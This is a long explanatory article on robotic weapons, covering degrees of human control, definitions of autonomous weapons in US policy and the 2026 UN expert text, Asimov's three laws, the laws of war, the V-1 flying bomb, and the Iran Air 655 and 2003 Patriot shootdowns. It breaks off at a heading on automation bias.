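# Robotic weapons from the V-1 to armed drones, and whether military robots can be made to follow safety rules

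## Weapon autonomy, the three laws and the laws of war

Robotic weapons steer, aim or fire without a person aboard. Engineers began experimenting with them during the First World War, and in 1944 Germany became the first country to use one on a large scale, the V-1 flying bomb. They now include automatic guns and missiles that defend ships and bases, armed aircraft whose pilots may be on another continent, and small explosive drones that search for targets. Some need a person's approval for every shot. Others can attack by themselves, and governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued since the early 2010s over what limits to place on them.

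The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. The American writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots a first law against harming people, and a robot built to follow it seems like the opposite of a weapon. The rules a weapon can follow, and whether the machine or the people around it must follow them, depend on how much a person controls, which jobs the machine does alone, and what the law already requires of anyone who attacks.

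### Degrees of human control

Robotic weapons are usually sorted by the part a person plays in each attack. A person can be in, on or out of "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, used these three degrees. An example shows how they differ. A gun sits on a motorised mount above the gate of an army depot, with a camera and software that picks out people, and at night somebody walks up to the fence.

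With a human in the loop, the software marks the figure on a screen and aims the gun. The gun fires only if a guard looks at the picture and presses a button, so it won't fire if the guard is asleep.

With a human on the loop, the gun fires by itself after, say, five seconds unless the guard presses a button to stop it. The equipment may be identical to that used with a human in the loop, but now the gun fires if the guard is asleep.

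With the human out of the loop, the guard switches the gun on at dusk and goes home. People have still chosen the gate, the hours, the patch of ground and the description that the software matches against, but nobody looks at this particular visitor before the gun fires.

Guns of roughly this sort exist. South Korea has the SGR-A1, a sentry robot for the demilitarised zone on its northern border. Alexander Velez-Green of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes it as able to identify and destroy targets autonomously. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, uses another gun, DODAAM's Super aEgis II, as its example of a robotic sentry weapon. Much of the argument over definitions concerns the difference between what such a gun can do and what its owners let it do.

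The degrees of autonomy also overlap. Suppose the gate gun raises forty alarms a night and gives the guard half a second to stop each shot. A human is on the loop only in the sense that the guard has a button to press. Human Rights Watch counts such a weapon as fully autonomous because the supervision is too limited to make a difference. In support, it cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons. Thurnher wanted them to have a human override, and thought the oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". The same worry applies to a guard who must approve each shot and approves all of them without looking.

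### Steering, finding, choosing, firing

It helps to consider a weapon's autonomy separately for each of the four tasks in an attack, since designers can automate any of them and leave the rest to people.

Steering means moving the weapon, or its barrel, to where it has to point. Finding means detecting something and working out what kind of thing it is. Choosing means deciding to attack that particular thing. Firing means releasing the force. A cruise missile, an unmanned weapon that flies on wings to its target and destroys itself there, can do all its own steering towards a point that somebody marked on a map before launch. It need not find or choose anything. A "fire and forget" missile does a little more. A person identifies the target and launches the missile, which then homes in without further help. The gate gun hardly steers, because it is bolted to a wall, but in its out-of-the-loop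 setting it finds and chooses targets and fires at them.

So people may choose every target for a weapon that flies hundreds of kilometres unaided, while a gun that never moves may select targets itself. Of the four tasks, choosing the target matters most in law. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a commentary from the US military academy at West Point, treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as central to the definition of an autonomous weapon.

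The US Defense Department makes the same distinctions in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises the definitions. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected. Fire-and-forget missiles therefore count as semi-autonomous, no matter how advanced their homing is.

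The Congressional Research Service equates "semi-autonomous" with "human in the loop", which is nearly right. If the guard at the gate marks four men beside a truck and lets the gun shoot them one after another, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American definition because a person selected the group. Whether a person approved each attack, as "human in the loop" implies, depends on whether the shooting counts as one attack or four.

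Finding and choosing can be hard to keep apart, too. A gun that flags every person near the fence has found people but has not chosen any of them. If an officer sets it to "fire at any armed adult inside the fence after dark", however, there is nothing left to choose once the software has found such a person. The officer might say that the choice was made when the setting was entered. An opponent would answer that the gun still chose the person, because the officer had entered only a description.

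### Why "autonomous" is a disputed word

Another dispute concerns supervised weapons. In a review of the American policy, Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons with a human on the loop. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) still uses the term "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems". A gate gun with an alert guard and a working stop button is therefore an autonomous weapon under the directive, but Human Rights Watch counts it as fully autonomous only if the guard's supervision is a formality.

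Other governments have defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly. France has reserved the term for a weapon that can change its own rules of operation. By that test the gate gun is not autonomous even when unattended, since it only applies the settings it was given. Some definitions are broad enough to include the land mine, which kills whoever steps on it with no human decision at the time, though the American directive excludes mines by name.

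The definition of an autonomous weapon determines what a ban would cover, so a government with a narrow enough definition can support a ban and keep everything in its arsenal.

As late as March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that states had not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons. That partly changed in September 2026, when a group of government experts adopted a description by consensus. They met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Arab News, 2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text "defining" such weapons. The lawyer Aurel Sari gives the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. In substance, a lethal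 autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technology that work together and can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

The chair calls the paragraph a "working characterization" in an automatic transcript of the session published by the United Nations, so "definition" is too strong a word for it. Turkey's delegate then stated for the record that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations and that the characterisation is descriptive and does not prejudge later understandings. No treaty contains the wording. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's members failed to agree in November 2026 on opening treaty negotiations, and that they left the experts to draft an instrument whose legal form is undecided.

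Still, the chair's remarks apply directly to the officer at the keyboard. Under *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), an earlier draft from the same expert group, a weapon already counted as autonomous even if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. In September the chair distinguished a group of targets that the people planning an attack have determined, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system works out what to hit. A weapon that works from a category remains within the characterisation. "Those four men by the truck" describes a group, but "any armed adult after dark" describes a category, so the opponent is right about a weapon given the second instruction.

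The chair also said that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On a strict reading, a gate gun with an unattended mode would count even if the guards never switched that mode on. The American directive relies more on intention. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from the special senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system".

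Sari's post also discusses the difficulty of deciding where a weapon ends. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for instance, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery if the battery can fire without it. The adopted phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network where any of several sensors may spot the target and any of several launchers may fire, the parts that make up the weapon can change from one attack to the next. Sari thinks that equipment nobody regards as a weapon might then need the legal review that states must give to new weapons. The chair thought the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

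### The three laws

Asimov had no such trouble with definitions, since the robots in the stories are plainly individuals with a brain apiece. The three laws appeared in full in "Runaround", a short story in the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*. In paraphrase:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must do what humans tell it to, unless this would break the first law.
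3. A robot must keep itself from being destroyed, unless this would break either of the laws above.

The ranking of the laws matters as much as their wording, and the plot of Asimov's "Runaround" depends on it. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous to robots. They gave the order casually, so the second law has only a weak effect, and Speedy's makers have strengthened the third law because the model is expensive. Speedy ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two laws balance. One of the men breaks the deadlock by walking out into the lethal heat, and Speedy comes to his rescue because the first law overrides the other two.

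Asimov based many plots on the laws going wrong, and critics have raised further objections. Two features stand out in a comparison with real weapons: the laws are instructions to the robot itself, which has to understand and apply them, and the first law makes no exception for enemies.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Unlike the three laws, the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, permits the killing of enemy combatants and places its duties on states and people. Three of its rules come up in almost every discussion of robotic weapons. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, states them most fully, but some military powers, including the United States and Turkey, have not joined it.

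Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. A guard at the gate must tell an enemy raider from a lost farmer. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a soldier who tells a fearful civilian from a threatening combatant by understanding what each intends.

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. It judges the attacker by what a reasonable commander could have expected beforehand, so an attack is not unlawful merely because it turns out badly.

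Under the principle of precaution, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, give warning where circumstances allow, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. When a weapon picks its own targets, it is unclear who verifies them and when. Sari (2026) addresses this problem in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

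### Where a constraint can sit

A safety constraint, meaning any rule that limits when a weapon may use force, has to be implemented somewhere. Suppose a public road runs past the depot and the army wants the gun never to fire towards the road.

An engineer can weld a steel stop to the mount so that the barrel will not turn that far, or write the same limit into the software. The limit then holds regardless of what the guard wants, until somebody with the right tools or password removes it. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a similar limit in Directive 3000.09. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete their attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or get further input from the operator.

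The commander can instead leave the mount alone and order the guards not to shoot towards the road. Armies call such standing orders rules of engagement. Under the directive, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must follow the rules of engagement, the law of war, applicable treaties and the weapon's safety rules. The directive is itself an order from a department to its staff. An order works only if people know and obey it, and whoever gave it can change it overnight.

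The constraint can also come from outside the army, through law or a contract. A treaty might forbid unattended guns beside public roads, and a member government could not lift the ban by itself without leaving or breaking the treaty. A supplier can similarly sell the gun, or the software in it, under a use restriction, a contract term that forbids the buyer to use it in certain ways. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, has a use restriction that rules out fully autonomous weapons operating without human oversight. The peace organisation WILPF recounts that the Pentagon pressed the company to change its terms in early 2026.

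## The V-1 flying bomb, 1944–1945

The V-1 did only the steering and firing by itself, two of the four tasks in an attack. It could not find a target, and the people who launched it had already chosen one, usually a city.

American engineers had tried to build such a weapon a generation earlier. *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* (Werrell, 1985) describes two projects from the First World War. In one, the US Navy hired Elmer Sperry, whose company made gyroscopes, to develop a "flying bomb", or aerial torpedo, in 1917. Sperry's automatic controls worked in seaplanes with a pilot aboard, but only one of twelve unmanned tests succeeded, and that one covered 1,000 yards. In another test, a pilotless seaplane flew well past its set distance of 14,000 yards, and observers last saw it heading out over the ocean.

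The Army's version, the Kettering Bug, came from Charles Kettering, inventor of the car self-starter. It was a small biplane with a skin of muslin and brown paper. A small propeller turned a cash-register counter, and after a set number of turns the mechanism cut the ignition and folded the wings. The Bug succeeded in seven of 24 attempts, and the war ended before either weapon saw combat.

The Navy's ordnance chief, Rear Admiral Ralph Earle, expected a flying bomb to land within about 2.4 km of its target after a 120 km flight. He wrote in November 1918 that it would be very valuable for bombarding cities but of little value against isolated forts or ships.

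### Why Germany built it

The German air force, the Luftwaffe, shelved a flying bomb in about 1939 because of problems with range, accuracy and cost. In June 1942, however, Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft production, gave the highest priority to a proposal for a pilotless bomber made of cheap materials. Werrell gives several reasons for the change. Germany captured France in 1940 and could then launch from much closer to England. Experts had thought that a bomb launched from Germany would need radio control, which the shorter distance made unnecessary. By 1942 the war had also depleted and scattered the Luftwaffe's forces, so an uncrewed bomber looked more attractive. Hitler wanted revenge for the bombing of German cities, and the air force wanted a weapon to match the army's V-2 rocket.

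### How it steered

The launch crew did all the aiming on the ground by setting a heading, a height and a distance. A catapult then launched the bomb up a ramp at about 320 km/h, because its pulsejet engine did not work below about 240 km/h. The U.S. Office of the Chief of Naval Operations' *The Flying Bomb* (1944) explains much of what happened after launch, based on wreckage found in England.

A clockwork mechanism could turn the bomb by up to about 40 degrees in the first few minutes of flight, so the ramp did not have to point straight at the target. After that, a gyroscope and a magnetic compass held the heading. The gyroscope, a spinning wheel that keeps its orientation, detected any swing off course at once and worked the rudder through a motor driven by compressed air. Because a gyroscope drifts over time, the compass kept correcting it. A barometric capsule, which responds to air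 pressure and therefore to height, controlled climb and descent.

A propeller 10 cm long measured how far the V-1 had flown. The air turned it during flight, and it drove a counter down from a number that the launch crew had set. After about 61 km the counter armed the warhead. When the counter reached zero, it fired two detonators in the tail, which locked the rudder and elevators and pushed out small plates to tip the bomb into a dive.

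The dive usually starved the engine of fuel and stopped it, so people underneath learned that they were safe as long as they could hear the buzzing. The length of the warning varied a good deal. Werrell cites a British survey of 205 dives in which 44 per cent of the engines stopped at the start of the dive and the bomb then glided for more than ten seconds, while 52 per cent stopped only shortly before impact.

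The British looked for a way to interfere with the V-1's steering. Air Chief Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded the air defences, reports in *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (1948) that there was no radio control to jam. A strong enough electromagnetic field could in theory have diverted the bombs, but generating one would have taken an impracticable amount of copper and electric power.

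### A worked example, and the real accuracy

Suppose a crew sets a bomb for a target 200 km away and it flies at 600 km/h. In still air it arrives after 20 minutes. The bomb's propeller measures distance through the air, not over the ground. If the bomb meets an unexpected headwind of 30 km/h, the counter still reaches zero after 20 minutes and the bomb dives. But its ground speed was only 570 km/h, so it has travelled 190 km and lands 10 km short.

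A crosswind of the same strength would push it about 10 km to one side, because the compass controls the bomb's heading, not its path over the ground. A heading error of one degree adds another 3.5 km sideways (200 km × tan 1°). A weak engine would cause a smaller error than either, because in still air a slow bomb takes longer to run down the counter but still dives in the right place.

*The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, a 2018 study of British archives by Evans and Delaney, estimates that half the bombs that reached the London region fell within 12.5 km of Tower Bridge, which it takes as the aiming point. This leaves out the worst failures, the bombs that never reached the region. German tests in the second half of 1944 included such failures, and according to Werrell, only 31 per cent of 258 bombs met the Luftwaffe's standard of success, which was to land within 30 km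 of the aiming point at a range of 225 km, or within 15 km at 100 km.

Londoners often said that the bombs fell in clusters. In *An Application of the Poisson Distribution*, an actuary named Clarke tested this idea on 144 square kilometres of south London. The Poisson distribution predicts how many squares on a map will get no hits, one hit, two hits and so on if every bomb is equally likely to land in any square. *The flying bomb and the actuary* (Shaw and Shaw, 2019), which set out to recreate Clarke's analysis, reports that the real hits followed this distribution. Chance alone produces some clusters, and it was enough to explain where the bombs fell within that part of the city.

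The V-1 was still useful against London. The wartime London Civil Defence Region covered 1,869 square kilometres, about the area of a circle with a radius of 24 km. Evans and Delaney found that 40 per cent of the hits in the region fell on the crowded core, which was 16 per cent of its area. They conclude that a weapon for terrorising a city of that size needs only crude accuracy. Earle had expected much the same in 1918.

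### Launches, losses and deaths

The first bombs reached England on 13 June 1944, a week after the Allied landings in Normandy. Only four arrived, and one killed six people in Bethnal Green, in east London. The attacks on Britain lasted until the end of March 1945.

| V-1s aimed at Britain | Werrell | Evans and Delaney |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 10,492 | 10,386 |
| Seen by the defenders, or otherwise a threat to them | 7,488 | 7,573 |
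| Destroyed by the defences | 3,957 | 3,986 |
| Hit the London region | 2,419 | 2,420 |

About 23 per cent of the bombs launched therefore hit London, or 32 per cent of those that the defenders saw. Werrell gives 6,184 civilians killed and 17,981 seriously injured. He links these casualties to the bombs that reached London, but also says that about 92 per cent of casualties were in the London area, so the totals probably cover the whole country. They exclude deaths among service personnel, which would add roughly 5 per cent to the casualties.

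Germany also fired V-1s at Antwerp, Liège and other targets on the continent, killing about 4,700 people, most of them civilians, by Werrell's count. The number launched at these targets is much less certain. Werrell gives 7,400 to 9,000, and Evans and Delaney give 12,094.

### Shooting down a target that could not dodge

Hill explains that the V-1 was hard for anti-aircraft gunners to hit, even though it flew straight and at a steady height. It crossed the coast at about 550 km/h, flying too high for the light guns to hit easily and too low for the heavy guns to swing round in time. Fighters were only slightly faster and had about five minutes to intercept it between the coast and the guns south of London. Some pilots slid a wing under the bomb's wing and flipped it over, which upset the gyroscope and made it crash.

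In mid-July Hill moved the guns from the hills south of London to the coast, without asking higher authority first. On the coast the radar had a clear view over the water, and the gunners could use shells with proximity fuses, which set off the shell when it came near its target. These shells were too dangerous to fire over inhabited land. By Werrell's figures the defences brought down 42 per cent of the bombs they saw before the move and 59 per cent in the seven weeks after it. Hill records that 97 bombs approached on 28 August, that the defences brought down 90 and that four reached London.

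The Luftwaffe could launch the V-1 from mainland Europe without risking its own men, as The National Archives points out. By Werrell's figures, the Allies lost 351 aircraft and nearly 2,200 aircrew bombing the launch sites, depots and factories. A wartime British study put the total cost to the Allies, including damage and lost production, at 3.8 times what Germany spent. Werrell still thinks the V-1 was a poor choice for Germany, because the Allies could afford the expense and Germany needed jet fighters and better anti-aircraft weapons more.

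The V-1 also frightened people. It killed about 3,000 people in its first five weeks, and Hill wrote that this "intermittent drizzle of malignant robots" seemed harder to bear than the heavier bombing of 1940.

### Deceiving the people who aimed it

A V-1 could not check its own position. Its launch crew could correct the next shot only if they learned where the last one had fallen, which was hard because the Luftwaffe could not get reconnaissance aircraft over London. About one bomb in twenty carried a radio transmitter so that ground stations could track it. Otherwise the Germans relied on newspapers, including the death notices, and on their agents in Britain.

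British intelligence controlled those agents. The bombs were falling short, mostly south of the Thames, and the agents reported that they were flying too far so that the Germans would shorten the range further. Werrell reports a calculation that moving the average point of impact about 10 km to the south-east would prevent 12,000 casualties a month. The government would also be steering bombs towards some of its own citizens to spare others. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for home security, opposed the plan on such grounds. He persuaded the cabinet but not Winston Churchill, and the deception went ahead.

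Researchers disagree about whether the deception had any effect. The average impact point for the main attack was in Dulwich, 5.6 km south of Tower Bridge. Evans and Delaney think guidance errors can account for this, and they note that German missile officers said they never changed their aim. But the deception could have worked by giving the Germans no reason to correct their aim. Werrell describes a German plot, based on the agents' reports, that put the average impact almost exactly on target. The transmitters showed the bombs falling short, but the German commander, Colonel Max Wachtel, decided that the transmitters must be faulty. By preventing a correction, the false reports could have saved lives in the more densely populated boroughs north of the river.

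### Every decision came before launch

On Sunday 18 June 1944, a V-1 hit the Guards' Chapel, near Buckingham Palace, and killed 121 worshippers. German leaders had chosen London as the target, but nobody had chosen the chapel. A crew in France had set the bomb's heading and distance counter before launch, and could not call it back afterward. The bomb could not tell a chapel from a barracks or detect people.

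Under the American definitions, the V-1 was not an autonomous weapon system, because it did not select targets. It would count as semi-autonomous if a whole city can be a target selected by a person. A weapon can therefore kill at random even when people make every choice. The V-1 endangered civilians because its errors were larger than any military target in London, and because people decided to fire it at a city anyway.

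The mechanism had one safety constraint, which kept the warhead unarmed for about the first 61 km and should have protected people near the ramp. Some bombs still exploded on the ramp, and Werrell thinks that accidents probably killed more Germans than the 185 who died in Allied bombing of the sites. The bomb had no sensor that responded to people or buildings, so no comparable device could have protected Londoners. A rule such as distinction could bind only the people who picked the target and ordered the launch, and they wanted to hit a city.

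### From copies to missiles that read the ground

The United States copied the V-1 almost at once. Salvaged parts reached Ohio on 13 July 1944, and within three weeks the Army Air Forces had built the first copy, the JB-2. By January 1945 their commander had ordered 75,000. A War Department message had already called the JB-2 a "terror weapon" because it was so inaccurate, but mainly practical objections stopped mass production. The programme would have cost $1.5 billion, taken a quarter of the shipping for the European theatre and cut the supply of bombs and shells. American factories had delivered about 1,385 when production ended in September 1945. The Navy's version, the Loon, flew from a submarine in 1947.

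The Americans also added human control during flight, with a radar station tracking the missile and an operator correcting its course by radio. In post-war tests this cut the average error to about 400 metres at a range of 160 km, compared with 8 km at 240 km for missiles on preset controls. The operator knew the missile's position but still could not see what it was about to hit.

The cruise missiles that the United States developed in the 1970s, including the Tomahawk, could correct errors in their estimated position. They relied mainly on inertial guidance, in which instruments measure every acceleration and a computer works out the position from those measurements. Small errors build up over time, so at intervals the missile compared the ground below with a stored map of heights, a method called terrain contour matching.

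In a simplified example, a missile flies 200 metres above sea level, and its radar altimeter measures 158, 152, 140 and 115 metres to the ground at four successive points. Subtracting each reading from 200 gives ground heights of 42, 48, 60 and 85 metres. On the stored map, the heights along this part of the planned route are 40, 55, 90 and 70 metres, but those along a parallel strip 300 metres to the left are 42, 48, 60 and 85. The missile is therefore 300 metres too far left, and the computer steers it back to the right. A real system uses many more readings. It also needs uneven ground, because every strip of a flat plain or the open sea has the same heights.

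With this method, a wind strong enough to push a V-1 10 km off target would cause only a temporary error. Conventional Tomahawks added a camera that compared the scene near the target with stored pictures, and later models added satellite navigation. This made them accurate enough for commanders to target a single building, such as a power station, whereas V-1 crews could target only a city. Since 2004 the Navy has also had Tomahawks with a satellite link that lets operators redirect a missile to a different target in flight.

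The missile uses these sensors to find its position. Unlike some weapons, a terrain-matching missile does not search for targets, and it cannot detect whether the building at the end of its route is still used as the planners believed. If a family has moved into an abandoned command post since the photographs were taken, the missile will still fly there, because the heights of the hills along its route have not changed.

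## Automatic defences: Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

British fighters chasing V-1s in 1944 had about five minutes to intercept each one. A warship may have less than two minutes to respond after its radar detects a missile flying just above the sea. Navies and armies therefore built defences that can fire without waiting for a person. In some of the worst mistakes made with these defences, however, a person fired the weapon or had the chance to stop it.

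### How much time a crew has

The curve of the Earth hides a sea-skimming missile from a ship's radar until it is close. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from at most about 27.5 kilometres away, according to a standard approximation (4.1 × (√20 + √5)). A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one travelling at 700 metres per second covers it in 39 seconds.

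The crew cannot use all of that time to decide. Suppose they want to destroy the missile 10 km from the ship, with an interceptor that averages 700 metres per second. The slower missile reaches the 10 km mark after 58 seconds, and the interceptor takes 14 seconds to get there. That leaves the crew 44 seconds to notice the missile, identify it and decide whether to fire. Against the faster missile they have 11 seconds, and if several missiles arrive together, they have the same few seconds to deal with all of them.

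In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark fired no weapons in its defence. A year later Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, cited the speed of missiles as his reason for keeping an Aegis cruiser in the Gulf. Iran had Silkworm anti-ship missiles on the coast, and Crowe put their flight time at "a matter of seconds" in an endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

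### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx is a warship's last line of defence, a 20 mm gun with six rotating barrels and its own two radars. In automatic mode it carries out the whole attack. One radar searches, and a computer works out the speed and course of whatever it detects. If an object is approaching fast enough and is on course to hit the ship, the second radar tracks it and the gun turns to follow. The gun opens fire at roughly 1.5 km, which a missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers in five seconds. The tracking radar also follows the bullets, so the computer can measure how far they miss by and correct the aim.

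Those tests of speed and course cannot distinguish a friendly aircraft from an enemy one, so the crew has to keep the gun from firing when friendly aircraft are near. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in July 1988, one of the two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on.

Aegis is a much bigger system of radar, computers, displays and missiles that can follow and attack many targets at long range. A crew can direct it by hand, or have the computers prepare a shot that a person must release. In a mode called Auto-Special, Aegis launches at any track (a radar contact it is following) that fits criteria the crew has entered, unless somebody stops it. Crews also enter rules for labelling tracks. One rule on the Vincennes relabelled an unidentified aircraft as "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 nautical miles away and flying above 55,000 feet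 at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, which is higher and faster than any ordinary airliner flies.

Patriot protects troops and bases on land. A typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the think tank CSIS. Its computers classify each object the radar tracks and show operators the result as an icon. In semi-automatic mode, an operator orders each launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires at qualifying targets unless an operator intervenes. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer, Raytheon, describing "automated operations" with a "man-in-the-loop" override, although a person who can only override the system is said to be "on the loop".

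ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists all three among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. When they operate this way, they meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon system. They had this capability decades before most of the public debate about such weapons began.

### Iran Air flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz and had entered Iranian territorial waters. Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on its regular route to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. The Vincennes shot it down seven minutes later. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could compare the crew's recollections with the ship's computer tapes.

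| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or believed by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Only a Mode III code, which any aircraft can send | A Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near launch | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Course | Inside its air corridor, 3.4 nautical miles from the centre | Off the usual airline path and moving to attack |

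The false identification began with a misdirected radio query. Ships and aircraft use "identification friend or foe" (IFF), in which one side transmits a query and the other's transponder answers with a code. An operator on the Vincennes pointed the query at the Airbus as it took off, then left it aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the aircraft flew away. The operator received one Mode II reply, which Fogarty thought could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, with unusual atmospheric conditions carrying the signal to the ship. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the track on the large screens.

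The label was believable because Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The crew had an airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late. The crew broadcast warnings on military and civilian emergency frequencies, some of them addressed to an "Iranian F-14". Fogarty concluded that the airline pilot probably wasn't listening to the civilian frequency, and that the wording did not make clear which aircraft was being warned.

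Captain Will Rogers told headquarters that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held fire when the aircraft passed that point. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. One gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other at the boats that books fell off the desks. In the last half-minute before the decision, a petty officer called out over the headsets that the aircraft was descending. That sailor's console showed it climbing, as did the console of the captain's main adviser on air defence, who passed on the spoken report without checking the number. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show height.

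The officer at the air-defence console had been pressing buttons out of order, and the computer kept responding with a prompt to select a weapon. Rogers turned the firing key, and seventeen seconds later two missiles left the ship. They hit the Airbus about 15 km away and killed all 290 people aboard.

### What a person in the loop did and didn't prevent

People took every step that mattered, so flight 655 is a poor example of a machine choosing the wrong target. Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if the computer's data had been his only source. The case does show that a crew can fully obey a rule requiring human approval and still shoot down an airliner. Rogers, who approved the shot, depended on other people's reports and had under four minutes, most of which he spent dealing with the gunboats.

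A fully automatic Aegis would not necessarily have spared the Airbus. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. Under American directives in the Gulf, ships also had to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", guidance that General George Crist, the regional commander, moved to correct afterwards. If the crew had set Aegis to attack any assumed enemy that kept closing on the ship, flight 655 would have met the criteria, and its climb would have helped only if the rule had included height.

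The senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since even at its true height the aircraft was low enough to attack. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away and outside the gun battle, offers a partial comparison. One of its operators read the Mode III code and correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian, taking it for a pilgrimage flight. The identification went no further. The operator remembered reporting it to an officer, who did not recall hearing it.

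The crew's version also reached the public first. Crowe initially described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot crews' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

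Just before three in the morning local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's screen showed the plane as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query and got no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

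The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found many causes. Programmers had based the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types sold around the world, rather than those Iraq was known to have, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, but the cockpit gave no warning. A second, unencrypted IFF mode could have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Most of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture. If they had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

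In a statement carried by Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and said the Patriot crew had followed procedures. Both accounts can be true, because the crew complied with the rules of engagement and the British board listed those rules among the causes.

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the command centre ordered the battery that was apparently under attack to launch status, and that the military's published summary did not explain the misidentification. Batteries with similar radars and software can make the same mistake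 about the same aircraft, though two reports of the same missile must have looked like confirmation.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It criticised the encrypted IFF, which had already done badly in exercises, and the weak links between air-defence units. It also found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of the campaign Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

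Those proportions make even a very good classifier dangerous. Suppose it recognises all nine missiles and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It will then raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms will be wrong. The real record was similar. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 0.005 per cent, yet two of 11 Patriot launches brought down allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense (2017). An operator who has watched thousands of flights pass safely has good reason to trust the machine, but has learned little about how often its alarms are correct.

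### Automation bias

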